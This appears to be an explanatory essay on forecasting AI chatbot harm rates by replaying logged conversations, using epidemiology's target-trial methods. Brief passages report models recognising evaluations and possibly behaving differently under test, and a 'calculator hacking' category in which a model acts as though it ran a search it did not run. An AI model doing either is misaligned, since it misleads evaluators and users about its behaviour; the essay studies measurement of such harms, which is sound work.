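# Estimating Harm Rates of AI Systems by Replaying Logs of Past Interactions

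## What log replay is and what it tries to measure

Log replay is a way to estimate, before a new AI system goes into general use, how often it will give harmful responses. An evaluator takes stored conversations between people and a system already in service (the source model, Y), removes Y's answer, has the new system (the candidate model, X) answer in the same place, and counts how many of the new answers are harmful. The estimate is most obviously useful to developers, who must decide whether to release X, but an outside auditor with access to suitable conversations can compute it too.

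The count is fairly easy to produce but harder to interpret, because the conversations took place under Y and the claim is about X. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use hospital records to judge a treatment that doctors gave for their own reasons, and much of this subject's vocabulary comes from epidemiology.

### One chat, replayed

In an invented example, a user of a chat service writes that she has slept badly for a month, and the source model suggests a regular bedtime. She replies that she has tried that, and the model asks whether she takes anything to help her sleep. In her third message, she names a sleeping pill and asks whether she can double the dose. The model answers, she thanks it, and the chat ends.

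The evaluator picks the third message as the point of replay and keeps the chat up to and including that message. This prefix contains her three messages and the model's two earlier replies. The evaluator removes the old answer about the dose, along with her thank-you, which was a reaction to words the candidate never wrote. The evaluator then feeds the prefix to the candidate and records the new response. A grader, which is a fixed procedure and usually a language model with written instructions, labels that response as harmful or not in a given category, here perhaps unsafe medical advice. Each chat yields one label, so if the evaluator repeats this over 200,000 prefixes and the grader marks 30 responses as harmful, the replay rate is 30 divided by 200,000, or 15 per 100,000 responses.

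Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied essentially this procedure at OpenAI to about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They drew user messages uniformly from recent traffic. Before fixing the grading categories, they searched the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed yet. Their graders labeled only the new final response, under 20 categories that range from hateful content to false claims about tool use. They write the replay rate as r(X→Y), where X is the model that writes the response and Y is the model whose log supplied the prefix. After X's release, they ran the same graders on its real traffic to get the realized rate, r(X), which can be compared with the forecast.

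Some of their categories are not harms in the ordinary sense. For example, "calculator hacking" means a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It is simplest to read "harmful" as "given a label by the grader" and to judge separately how bad each labeled behavior is.

### What the rate counts

A harm rate has a numerator, a denominator and a period, and most confusion comes from the denominator. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one week 1,000 people hold 5,000 conversations with a model, which writes 50,000 responses (or "turns"), ten of them harmful. The rate per turn is 20 per 100,000 wherever those ten responses fall. The other rates depend on how they cluster:

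| Where the ten harmful responses fall | Per 100,000 turns | Per 100,000 conversations | Per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| One each for ten users | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

Someone who wants to know how many people a model exposes to harmful responses needs the last column, which can't be calculated from the first column alone. That number also depends on the length of the period. More people will receive at least one harmful response over a year than over a week, even if the rate per turn stays the same.

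The gap also appears in real data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages contain them. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures are not harm rates, because they describe the users rather than the quality of the answers. But they show that the same phenomenon can look five or seven times as common when it is counted by user instead of by message.

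Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 assistant turns, which is the natural unit for replay because each prefix yields one new response. When turns are sampled uniformly, a chat with forty user messages has forty chances of being selected, so long conversations weigh heavily in the result.

A harmful response is also different from harm to a person. A grader can read the response, but any harm to the person comes later, if at all. The woman with the sleeping pills may follow bad advice, ignore it, or ask her pharmacist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. The study looked mainly for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or goes on to do. Severe potential for distorting beliefs,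 such as when a model confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the damage had actually happened, such as a user who regrets sending a message the model drafted, or who has acted on a false belief. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since people who regret following a chatbot's guidance may never return to say so. Replay provides even less evidence of actual damage, because the user in the log never saw the new response and so could not have written a later message regretting it.

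### Why ordinary safety tests do not give a rate

Developers test models heavily before release, but the failure rates from those tests do not measure how often models fail in use, because testers deliberately choose hard prompts. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 as complying with its guidelines 91% of the time, so about 9% of cases fell short. That 9% is not a rate in use because OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of all messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and most of those are presumably easier to handle than the test cases.

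Figures in Williams and colleagues' appendix suggest that test results can't simply be scaled down to estimate rates in real use. OpenAI maintains a set of "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On these, GPT-5.4 produced unsafe responses in 21.0% of the harassment cases and 6.7% of the sexual-content cases. In real use, disallowed sexual content was more common than harassment, at 110.2 responses per 100,000 turns compared with 63.4. An evaluator would have to divide the test rate by roughly 330 for harassment and 60 for sexual content, and could learn those factors only from the real rates that the test was meant to replace.

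Models also often recognize tests, and may behave differently when they do. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations.

Difficult tests are still better suited to severe and very rare harms, which a random sample of ordinary chats will probably miss. OpenAI's announcement of its replay method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), states that the experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

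### Some ideas borrowed from epidemiology

Replay is a way to answer a "what if" question, and epidemiologists have an established way of stating such questions. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) explains it for stroke researchers. Each patient has a potential outcome for each treatment they might receive, and the researcher sees only the outcome under the treatment actually given. Similarly, in a chat service, the question about the sleeping pill has one response under Y and another under X, and the log holds only Y's. The causal effect of changing the treatment is the difference between the potential outcomes. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* points out that this effect can never be observed directly, because it compares the same individual at the same time under two different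 conditions.

Medical researchers avoid this problem through randomization, which means assigning treatments by chance. A chat service could do the same by randomly choosing X or Y at the start of each chat. Apart from the model, the two sets of chats would then differ only by chance.

Without random assignment, a comparison can be confounded, meaning that some other factor influences both who gets which treatment and how things turn out. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells the standard example, which compares two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). Yet the less invasive procedure had the higher overall success rate, 83% of 350 patients against 78% of another 350, because doctors had mostly used it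 for small stones, which are easier to treat. Similarly, if a chat service gives model X to paying subscribers who mostly write code, and model Y to everyone else, X will look safer even when the two models behave identically.

Selection bias comes from how cases get into the data. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* uses the term strictly, for an association that selection creates when both the treatment and the outcome affect whether a case is included. Epidemiologists also use it more loosely for any sample that misrepresents the population of interest. For example, a log containing only chats that users had marked with a thumbs-up would overrepresent conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which Sharma and colleagues found received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

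Unlike in medicine, an evaluator can obtain the missing potential outcome, at least for the response itself, by running X on a prefix that Y has already answered. If the evaluator replays two models on the same prefixes, differences between their users cannot confound the comparison, because both models receive the same requests from the same people. Replay does not remove selection bias, however, because every model replayed on an unrepresentative log is tested on the same unrepresentative sample.

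### From advertising logs to chat logs

The idea of log replay is older than chatbots. Bottou and colleagues worked on the system that places ads on Bing's search pages. Testing a change to that system on live users usually took a couple of months and required fully implementing the change. So they used data they already had to ask how the system would have performed if a different model had been in place when the data was collected.

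Some systems can be evaluated by simple replay. To find out how a new image classifier would have done, one can run it on the stored, labeled images and average the errors. Bottou and colleagues explain that this works only if the evaluator knows every causal step between the thing changed and the thing measured. Medical treatment doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can compute how a patient's body would have responded to a different treatment. Online advertising doesn't meet it either, because, as they note, we don't know enough about how people work to compute whether someone would have clicked on an ad.

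To estimate clicks, they therefore made small random changes to the threshold that an advertisement must clear to win a prominent place. They logged 22 million result pages over five weeks and reweighted them according to how likely each would have been under a different threshold. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate slice of traffic where the threshold really was about 18% lower.

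The same condition determines what chat replay can measure. The evaluator changes the model and measures the grader's label. For a plain text answer, this requires running only the candidate model and the grader, and the evaluator can run both. If the candidate searches the web before it answers, the evaluator must also supply search results like those it would have received. Replay alone cannot measure what the user does next, because that depends on the user as well as the model.

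Williams and colleagues cite Bottou's work as the precedent for holding the historical context fixed while changing the model. Three of them described a forerunner of their method on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. OpenAI announced the full version as "deployment simulation" on June 16, 2026.

### When the two rates agree

The central question about log replay is when r(X→Y), the rate in replay, equals r(X), the rate that real use would show. It helps to write both out. Let $D_Y(h)$ be the share of prefix $h$ in the source model's log, and $D_X(h)$ its share among the contexts that the candidate will meet after release. Let $q_X(h)$ be the probability that X's response to $h$ gets the harmful label in replay, and $p_X(h)$ the same probability in real use. Then, leaving aside the luck of a finite sample,

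$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\, q_X(h), \qquad r(X) = \sum_h D_X(h)\, p_X(h).$$

The rates agree if the same grader is used throughout, people bring the same mix of contexts to X as they brought to Y, and X responds in replay as it would in service. The last two conditions are not safe to assume. People may bring new kinds of requests to a more capable model. Bottou and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own setting, where they explicitly assumed that users and advertisers would not react to the change.

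A shift in the mix of conversations can matter a good deal because harm is unevenly spread across topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a candidate gives 100 harmful responses per 100,000 in personal chats and 1 per 100,000 in coding chats. On a log that is 10% personal chats and 90% coding chats, its replay rate is 10.9 per 100,000. If personal chats make up 20% of its traffic after release, the realized rate is 20.8, so the replay underestimates it by nearly half even though it reproduced the candidate's behavior perfectly.

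The estimated and realized rates can also agree because errors offset each other. An unrealistic replay setting may push the estimate up while a change in the mix of users pulls it down, and Williams and colleagues note that these errors can partly cancel. OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models differed from the realized rates by a median factor of only 1.5, but a close match in one category is weak evidence that the replay was realistic or that the mix of users stayed the same.

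## Writing the replay down as a target trial

A replay study involves many small decisions, such as which messages to sample, what settings to give the candidate model, and which model to compare it with. Any of them can push the replay rate away from the realized rate, and an evaluator can easily make one without noticing. Epidemiologists who work with medical records have the same problem. Many now address it by first describing the randomized trial they would have run if they could, which they call the target trial. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) sets out the version of the method that later guides build on.

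### The method in medicine

Hernán and Robins hold that a study comparing treatments through medical records is usually an attempt to copy some trial, even if the researchers never describe that trial. Without a description, nobody can check how closely the study matches it. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the method to two steps. Researchers write the protocol of the trial that would answer their question, then use the available data to follow it as closely as possible. The trial must be pragmatic, meaning it compares treatments under ordinary conditions, because routine records cannot reproduce a placebo or close monitoring.

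The protocol has seven parts. Hernán and Robins illustrate them with the question of whether combined hormone therapy (estrogen plus progestin) after menopause changes the five-year risk of breast cancer:

- **Eligibility criteria:** women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years.
- **Treatment strategies:** staying off hormones, or starting them and continuing unless a serious illness such as a heart attack or cancer intervenes.
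- **Assignment:** chance decides which strategy each woman gets, and she knows which one it is.
- **Follow-up:** from the moment of assignment until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or the end of five years.
- **Outcome:** a breast cancer that an oncologist diagnoses in that period.
- **Causal contrast:** the exact comparison of interest. The intention-to-treat effect compares women by the strategy they were assigned, even if they later abandon it. The per-protocol effect compares what would happen if everyone kept to her strategy.
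- **Analysis plan:** how to calculate these effects, and how to allow for women who drop out.

The researchers then look in the records for a stand-in for each part of the trial. They put each eligible woman in the group that matches what she did at the start. Because the women and their doctors chose the treatment, the researchers have to adjust for the factors that influenced both that choice and the risk of cancer. If the database lacks an important factor, the imitation of random assignment fails. The researchers also have to check what the records mean, because a "breast cancer" code in an insurance database may stand for a diagnosis, or only for a doctor's suspicion and an order for a test.

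Timing causes many of the avoidable errors. Eligibility, assignment and the start of counting should all fall at the same moment, time zero. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) lists common mistakes for each part of the protocol, such as using information recorded after time zero to decide who is eligible, or starting from whatever variables the database contains instead of from a decision that somebody has to make. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) calls such errors "self-inflicted", which fits because researchers can avoid them without collecting better data.

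### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known example also concerns hormone therapy, but with heart disease as the outcome. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts how American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, while several observational studies reported large reductions in heart disease among users. A 1998 pooled analysis of such studies estimated a relative risk of 0.66 for combined therapy (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84), or about a third less heart disease than among non-users. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of over 16,000 women, reported a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), meaning that women assigned to hormones developed heart disease at a rate about 29% higher than the comparison group.

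Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. But many of the observational studies also had a design flaw, because they compared women who were already taking hormones, often for years, with women who had never taken them. Hernán and Robins point out that no randomized trial could make this comparison, because a trial has to start when the treatment does.

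An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 do not, and only 100 women in each group are at risk of a heart attack. In the first two years, 30 women on hormones have heart attacks, compared with 10 in the other group. After that the hormones have no effect, and a tenth of the remaining at-risk women in each group have heart attacks, 7 on hormones and 9 off them. A study that enrolls women without a past heart attack at the two-year mark would record 7 cases among 970 users and 9 among 990 non-users. The hormones would seem to cut the risk by about 20%, although over the whole period they nearly doubled it, from 19 cases to 37.

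*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, which *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* lists among the studies that had suggested a benefit. It treated the data as a sequence of trials, each comparing the eligible women who started combined therapy at that time with those who did not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up. The apparent protection had almost disappeared, and the estimate for the first two years now suggested harm, as in the randomized trial.

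This is good evidence that design matters, but it has limits. The interval for the first two years includes 1, so the re-analysis would not have established harm by itself, and the team already knew the trial's result. The mix of women also seems to have mattered. The hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, though both estimates are imprecise. Hernán and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with the trial to differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up. *Point*, a commentary on studies of people who are already exposed, describes another approach. Researchers on the observational arm of the Women's Health Initiative kept the existing users but grouped them by how long they had taken hormones, and their findings for heart disease were then consistent with the trial's.

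### The TARGET statement

A target trial is of little use to readers if the published study doesn't describe it. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, a systematic review of 200 such studies, found that they often left out necessary information. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues responded with a 21-item checklist, the TARGET statement, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists it as published in both *JAMA* and the *BMJ* in 2025.

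The core of the checklist is a pair of matching lists, one specifying each part of the target trial and the other explaining how the researchers carried it out with their data. Cashin and colleagues also add an eighth component, the identifying assumptions, to the seven from 2016. These are the conditions under which the effect can be estimated from the data at all. The usual example is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Authors should also report how many people they assessed and excluded, give absolute as well as relative effects, and test how far the result depends on their choices.

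Cashin and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge a study's bias or quality, since a complete report can describe a bad study. They also advise against the phrase "emulated trial", because readers may take it to mean that somebody ran a randomized trial.

### A protocol for a chat assistant

There appears to be no published replay study of an AI system in this format, so the protocol below applies the framework to an invented example. A company runs a general chat assistant on model Y and wants to know how often model X would give unsafe medication advice. It has a random sample of 100,000 logged turns, each consisting of a user's message and everything before it in the chat. "Unsafe medication advice" means a response that recommends or approves a dose, a combination of drugs, or stopping a drug, when doing so would endanger the person described in the conversation. Most turns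 have nothing to do with medicine, but they stay in the denominator because the company wants the rate across all of the assistant's traffic.

| Protocol part | Ideal trial on live traffic | Replay version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | All chats that users start in a chosen month, apart from exclusions fixed in advance, such as the company's own test accounts | 100,000 user messages drawn at random from last month's log, with the same exclusions and no use of anything recorded after the message |
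| Treatment strategies | X or Y answers every message in the chat, with the service's usual tools and instructions | X or Y writes one response to the stored prefix, with tools and instructions rebuilt as closely as possible |
| Assignment | The service picks X or Y by chance when the chat begins | The evaluator gives every prefix to both models |
| Follow-up from time zero | From the first message to the end of the chat | From the chosen user message to the end of the one new response |
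| Outcome | A grader labels each response as unsafe medication advice or not, without knowing which model wrote it | The same grader, with the same instructions, labels the new response |
| Causal contrast | The rate per 100,000 turns if X answered all chats, minus the rate if Y did | r(X→Y) minus r(Y→Y), where r(Y→Y) is the rate when Y answers prefixes from its own log again |
| Analysis plan | Compare the rates in the two groups, allowing for users who start several chats | Compare the two labels for each prefix and average over the log, allowing for users who supply several prefixes |

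The two versions differ most in the treatment strategies and the follow-up. In the ideal trial, X handles the whole chat, whereas in the replay it takes over from Y partway through and writes one response. Hernán and Robins accept that researchers can rarely emulate the trial they would most like to run. They recommend choosing the closest trial that the data can support and explaining how it differs from the ideal.

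In the target trial for replay, Y conducts the chat up to a randomly chosen user message, X or Y is picked at random to write the next response, and measurement ends there. Replay can follow this protocol closely, but the result is narrower than what the company wanted to know. Suppose that X, unlike Y, tends to ask early on what other medicines a person takes. In a live chat, the user might then mention a blood thinner, and X would take it into account when she later asked about painkillers. The blood thinner isn't in her stored prefix, because Y never asked. The replay would miss both the benefit of X's early question and any new mistakes X might make with the extra information.

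The distinction between intention-to-treat and per-protocol effects also applies to replays. Suppose the company's servers pass some of X's chats to a smaller model when demand is high. The intention-to-treat rate for X covers every chat assigned to X, including those the smaller model answered. The per-protocol rate is what the rate would be if X answered them all. A replay in which X answers every prefix corresponds to the per-protocol rate. To estimate the intention-to-treat rate, the evaluator would also have to reproduce the handovers.

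### The quantity that replay estimates

The earlier formula for the replay rate can also be written in terms of single responses. With $D_Y$ again the mix of prefixes in Y's log, let $g(h,a)$ be 1 if the grader marks response $a$ to prefix $h$ as harmful, and 0 if not. Then

$$r(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(\cdot \mid h)}\big[g(h,a)\big]\Big].$$

The inner average is over X's possible responses to a single prefix. Language model outputs are usually partly random, so X might answer the same question about sleeping pills unsafely in 3 runs out of 100, which makes the inner average, written $q_X(h)$ in the earlier formula, 0.03. The outer average is the mean of these probabilities over all the prefixes in the log. The label depends on the prefix as well as the response, since "two tablets are fine" may be sound advice for one user and dangerous for another who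 has mentioned liver disease.

The evaluator needs only one response per prefix. A single label of 0 or 1 gives little information about that prefix, but the mean of 100,000 such labels is an unbiased estimate of r(X→Y). *Target trial emulation*, a guide for health researchers, distinguishes the estimand (the quantity of interest), the estimator (the method of calculating it) and the estimate (the resulting number). If the grader marks 40 of the company's 100,000 new responses as unsafe, the estimand is r(X→Y), the estimator is the share of responses marked unsafe, and the estimate is 40 per 100,000.

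What the company really wants to know is the realized rate r(X), which has $D_X$ and $p_X$, the values for real use, in place of $D_Y$ and $q_X$. The gap between the two rates splits into two sums:

$$r(X \to Y) - r(X) = \sum_h \big[D_Y(h) - D_X(h)\big]\, q_X(h) \; + \; \sum_h D_X(h)\,\big[q_X(h) - p_X(h)\big].$$

The first sum is the error from prefix shift, the difference between the logged contexts and the future ones. The second is the error from imperfect environment fidelity, meaning that X behaves differently in the replay than in service.

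Suppose that 2% of the messages in the company's log are medication questions, that X answers 2% of these unsafely in the replay, and that it never gives unsafe medication advice elsewhere. This gives the forecast of 40 per 100,000. After release, medication questions rise to 3% of traffic, and a live search tool that was missing from the replay lowers the unsafe share of answers to 1.5%. The realized rate is then 45 per 100,000. The forecast was only 5 too low because the first sum, −20, and the second, +15, mostly canceled.

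*Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (Yiu, Fong and colleagues, 2022) discusses the medical counterpart of prefix shift. Its basic method assumes that the people in the target trial have the same mix of characteristics as the people in the records. If the mix differs and the analyst knows the new mix, she can recalculate the average effect for it. If she doesn't know the new mix, she can report effects separately for each kind of patient.

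Replay allows both options. If the company can predict that medication questions will rise to 3% of traffic, it can give them more weight. Otherwise, it can report that X answered 2% of medication questions unsafely and let readers apply their own guess about future traffic. But reweighting can make a forecast less accurate. In the example, it would raise the forecast from 40 to 60, further from the actual 45, because it would remove only one of two errors that had been offsetting each other.

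### Every prefix in every arm

Assignment is the weak point of a medical emulation. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, which compares Swedish heart records with a randomized trial, describes assignment as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its explicit emulation. The trial assigns treatment by chance, while in the records it follows clinical practice. In replay, the evaluator controls assignment completely. Both arms, X and Y, answer the same prefixes, so there is nothing to adjust for, at least for outcomes that the grader can read in the response itself. Hidden factors can still bias the result if the evaluator compares X's replay with figures from a different group of users.

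Epidemiologists sometimes do something similar with patient records. When a patient's early record fits two strategies, such as "start hormones within three months" and "never start", Hernán and Robins suggest entering her in the data twice, once under each strategy. The researchers remove a copy once her record departs from its strategy, and then correct for the bias that these removals can cause. But both copies use the same patient's record, so if she dies in the second month without having started hormones, her death counts under both strategies. When an evaluator copies a prefix, each copy gets its own new response.

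Replay also reduces some other common difficulties. Medical comparisons require positivity, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. *Target trial emulation* notes that this can fail when clinical guidelines dictate the choice for certain patients. In replay, positivity holds for any prefix that both models can accept. It fails, for example, when a prefix contains a photograph of a pill bottle and X reads only text. Blinding is easier too. Doctors know which of their patients take hormones and may look harder for cancer in them. In replay, an evaluator can withhold the model's name from the grader, though the grader may still recognize a model with a distinctive style.

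The remaining threats concern what "model X" means, whose messages are in the log, how accurate the grader is, and what happens after the response. The first involves what epidemiologists call consistency. *Target trial emulation* explains that an estimated effect becomes ambiguous if a study lumps together different versions of a treatment. Model X also has different versions, which vary in their instructions, tools, sampling settings and access to memories of past chats. If the replayed version lacks something the released one has, the evaluator has measured a different treatment, even if assignment was perfect.

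These problems distort a harm rate more than a comparison between models. Suppose the grader correctly marks 40 of X's responses and 60 of Y's as unsafe, but misses half of the unsafe responses from each model. The true counts are 80 and 120. X still gives a third fewer unsafe answers than Y, but both estimated rates are half their true values. A company that only wants to know whether X is safer than Y can tolerate this error. A company that has promised to keep unsafe medication advice below 50 per 100,000 turns would release X and break its promise.

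*Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) argues that the word "emulation" implies a greater likeness to a randomized trial than medical records can achieve, since they cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. This objection applies less to replay, because the evaluator assigns the models and can blind the grader. Replay is a small experiment on an observational sample of prefixes, so it falls outside the strict scope of the TARGET statement, which covers observational studies that adjust for confounding. But "emulation" could still mislead readers, because in a live trial, unlike in replay, the user would receive the answer and could reply to it.

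## Which logged interactions are eligible

Giving both models the same prefixes makes the comparison between them fair, but only for the prefixes in the sample. The company excludes some products, interactions that users' privacy choices rule out, and anything its software cannot process. Each exclusion changes the population that the harm rate describes.

### From all traffic to the replayed sample

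Williams and colleagues started with ChatGPT conversations in which the responses came from a GPT-5-series "Thinking" model, which reasons before it answers. They kept only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which don't appear in the user's history), chats by OpenAI employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because their software could not yet process them. They then sampled user turns uniformly from the remaining conversations.

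They accept that their rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic. The denominator excludes Enterprise customers, conversations about an uploaded file, and users who had refused the use of their data. The check after release covered the same slice, so the forecast and the realized rate could agree perfectly even if the excluded traffic had a far higher harm rate.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also drew on ChatGPT's logs, but to learn what people use it for rather than how often it misbehaves. This study too excluded users who had opted out of data sharing, along with users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. A replay built on its sample would omit the same data.

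Williams and colleagues separately measured misbehavior in about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI's own employees. Neither study reports harm rates for the rest of the traffic it left out, so the table lists possible harms and not findings:

| Traffic left out | Harms that could go unseen |
|---|---|
| Users who refuse data sharing, and Temporary Chats | Bad answers to questions that people want no record of, such as those about an illness, a crime or an affair |
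| Deleted conversations | Responses that upset or embarrassed the user |
| Banned accounts | Help with fraud, violence and other deliberate misuse |
| Users under 18 | Unsafe advice to teenagers, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot |
| Users who have not logged in | Harms to casual and first-time users |
| Conversations with attachments | A misread lab report, or obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a file |
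| API traffic | Harms in other companies' products, such as companion apps |
| Coding agents | Deleted files and leaked passwords |
| Enterprise customers | Errors in professional work, or disclosure of confidential material |

How much an exclusion matters depends on its size and on how unusual the excluded traffic is. If the filters remove a share $w$ of all turns, the rate over all traffic is

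$$r_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{kept}} + w\,r_{\text{removed}}.$$

Suppose the filters remove 10% of turns and the replay gives a rate of 20 per 100,000 for the rest. If the removed turns have the same rate, the overall rate is also 20. If their rate is ten times as high, the overall rate is 38, but the replay result is the same. Williams and colleagues report their final sample sizes but not the share of traffic that each filter removed, so readers cannot make even this rough calculation for ChatGPT.

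A company can improve software that fails on attachments, so that fewer chats are excluded for that reason. When people have refused to have their chats replayed, the company can at most report how many are missing.

### Who agrees to be studied

Medical researchers have long had to worry that consent affects who ends up in their data. *The Ideal Trial* (2026) discusses an attempt to answer a question about asthma with data from HealthNuts, a long-term study that recruited infants aged 11 to 15 months at immunization clinics. The target trial would have followed children from birth, and their families would have agreed to an experiment. The HealthNuts families joined later and had not agreed to an experiment. *The Ideal Trial* treats this mismatch as a possible source of bias beyond ordinary confounding.

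A chatbot's data-sharing setting works in a similar way. If people switch sharing off on principle, whatever they talk about, their absence biases the estimated harm rate very little, but if they do it because of what they talk about, the log will contain too few of the most sensitive conversations. Researchers can't tell from the log which explanation is right, because the conversations they would need to check are missing.

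Outside auditors face a stricter version of the problem when they ask people to donate their chat histories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing platform, paid them for their complete histories, and describes the result as a convenience sample of people willing to share their history for compensation. Willingness matters particularly for health, since someone hiding a diagnosis from her family may not share every chat, even for pay. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. That suits a study of how habits change over time, but a harm rate from those histories would apply only to committed users, not to someone who tries a chatbot twice.

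### Only what was known at time zero

Every eligibility filter should use only information that existed at time zero, which in replay is the moment of the chosen user message. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, give an example from surgery. A study compared single knee replacement with staged replacement of both knees, and included only patients who answered a questionnaire 12 months later. The comparison is biased if the type of operation affects who answers and lasting pain affects both answering and the outcome. They also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned timing.

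An evaluator choosing prefixes may use the user's message, the earlier turns, the date, and the settings at the time, but not the old response, the user's reaction to it, any rating, or the conversation's final length. An evaluator can accidentally break this rule by keeping only "complete" conversations, meaning those in which the user wrote again. This removes every user who left after reading the old response, including any who left because it was bad.

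Privacy filters sometimes have to break the rule. A user might ask about a lump in January, get a frightening answer, and delete the chat in February. The company must respect the deletion, even though the old model's response has then influenced which prefixes survive. The effect would tend to grow as the log ages, much as the most vulnerable women had already dropped out of the group of long-term hormone users. Sampling soon after the conversations take place limits this problem.

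The same criteria must also apply to both models. Noma lists asymmetric criteria among the common errors in eligibility, and technical failures can introduce this asymmetry in replay. If the candidate can't process 2,000 of the prefixes and the evaluator drops them for the candidate only, the comparison no longer uses the same requests for both models.

*Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (2026) recommends that researchers show any changes to their eligibility criteria in a flow diagram like those used in randomized trials. A diagram for a replay should count turns as well as users at each step, because a filter that removes 5% of users could remove 1% or 30% of turns.

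### Prefixes chosen because the old model failed

Replaying only the conversations in which the old model misbehaved can make a model look improved when nothing has changed, because those conversations were chosen based on the old model's responses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a log holds 100,000 prefixes. On 1% of them the old model fails with probability 0.5, and on the rest with probability 0.001. The log will then contain about 500 failures from the 1,000 difficult prefixes and 99 from the 99,000 easy ones. The evaluator collects these 599 prefixes and replays the same old model on them. It fails again on about half of the 500 and on almost none of the 99. With $q_Y(h)$ as the old model's probability of failing on prefix $h$, the expected failure rate is

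$$\frac{\sum_h D_Y(h)\,q_Y(h)^2}{\sum_h D_Y(h)\,q_Y(h)} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.42.$$

The evaluator chose only prefixes on which the model had failed, so its failure rate on them in the log is 100%. In the replay, it fails on 42% of them. Its failure rate appears to have fallen by more than half, although the model has not changed.

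This is regression to the mean. Each logged failure was partly due to chance, so some do not recur on replay. If the evaluator also replayed the 99,401 prefixes where the model originally behaved well, the model would fail on about 349 of them, bringing the total back to 599.

Replaying the old model next to the candidate removes this illusion, because the candidate's failure rate is then compared with 42% instead of 100%. But the set of prefixes is still biased against the old model. Suppose the candidate is equally unsafe overall, but its difficult 1% is unrelated to the old model's. On the 599 prefixes, it would fail only about 0.6% of the time, its ordinary rate. It would look 70 times safer than the old model because the evaluator searched only for the old model's weak spots.

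Developers build sets like this to find out whether they have fixed known faults. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI states that it built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The card also has separate sections for factual errors in cases that users had flagged and for prompts representative of ChatGPT usage.

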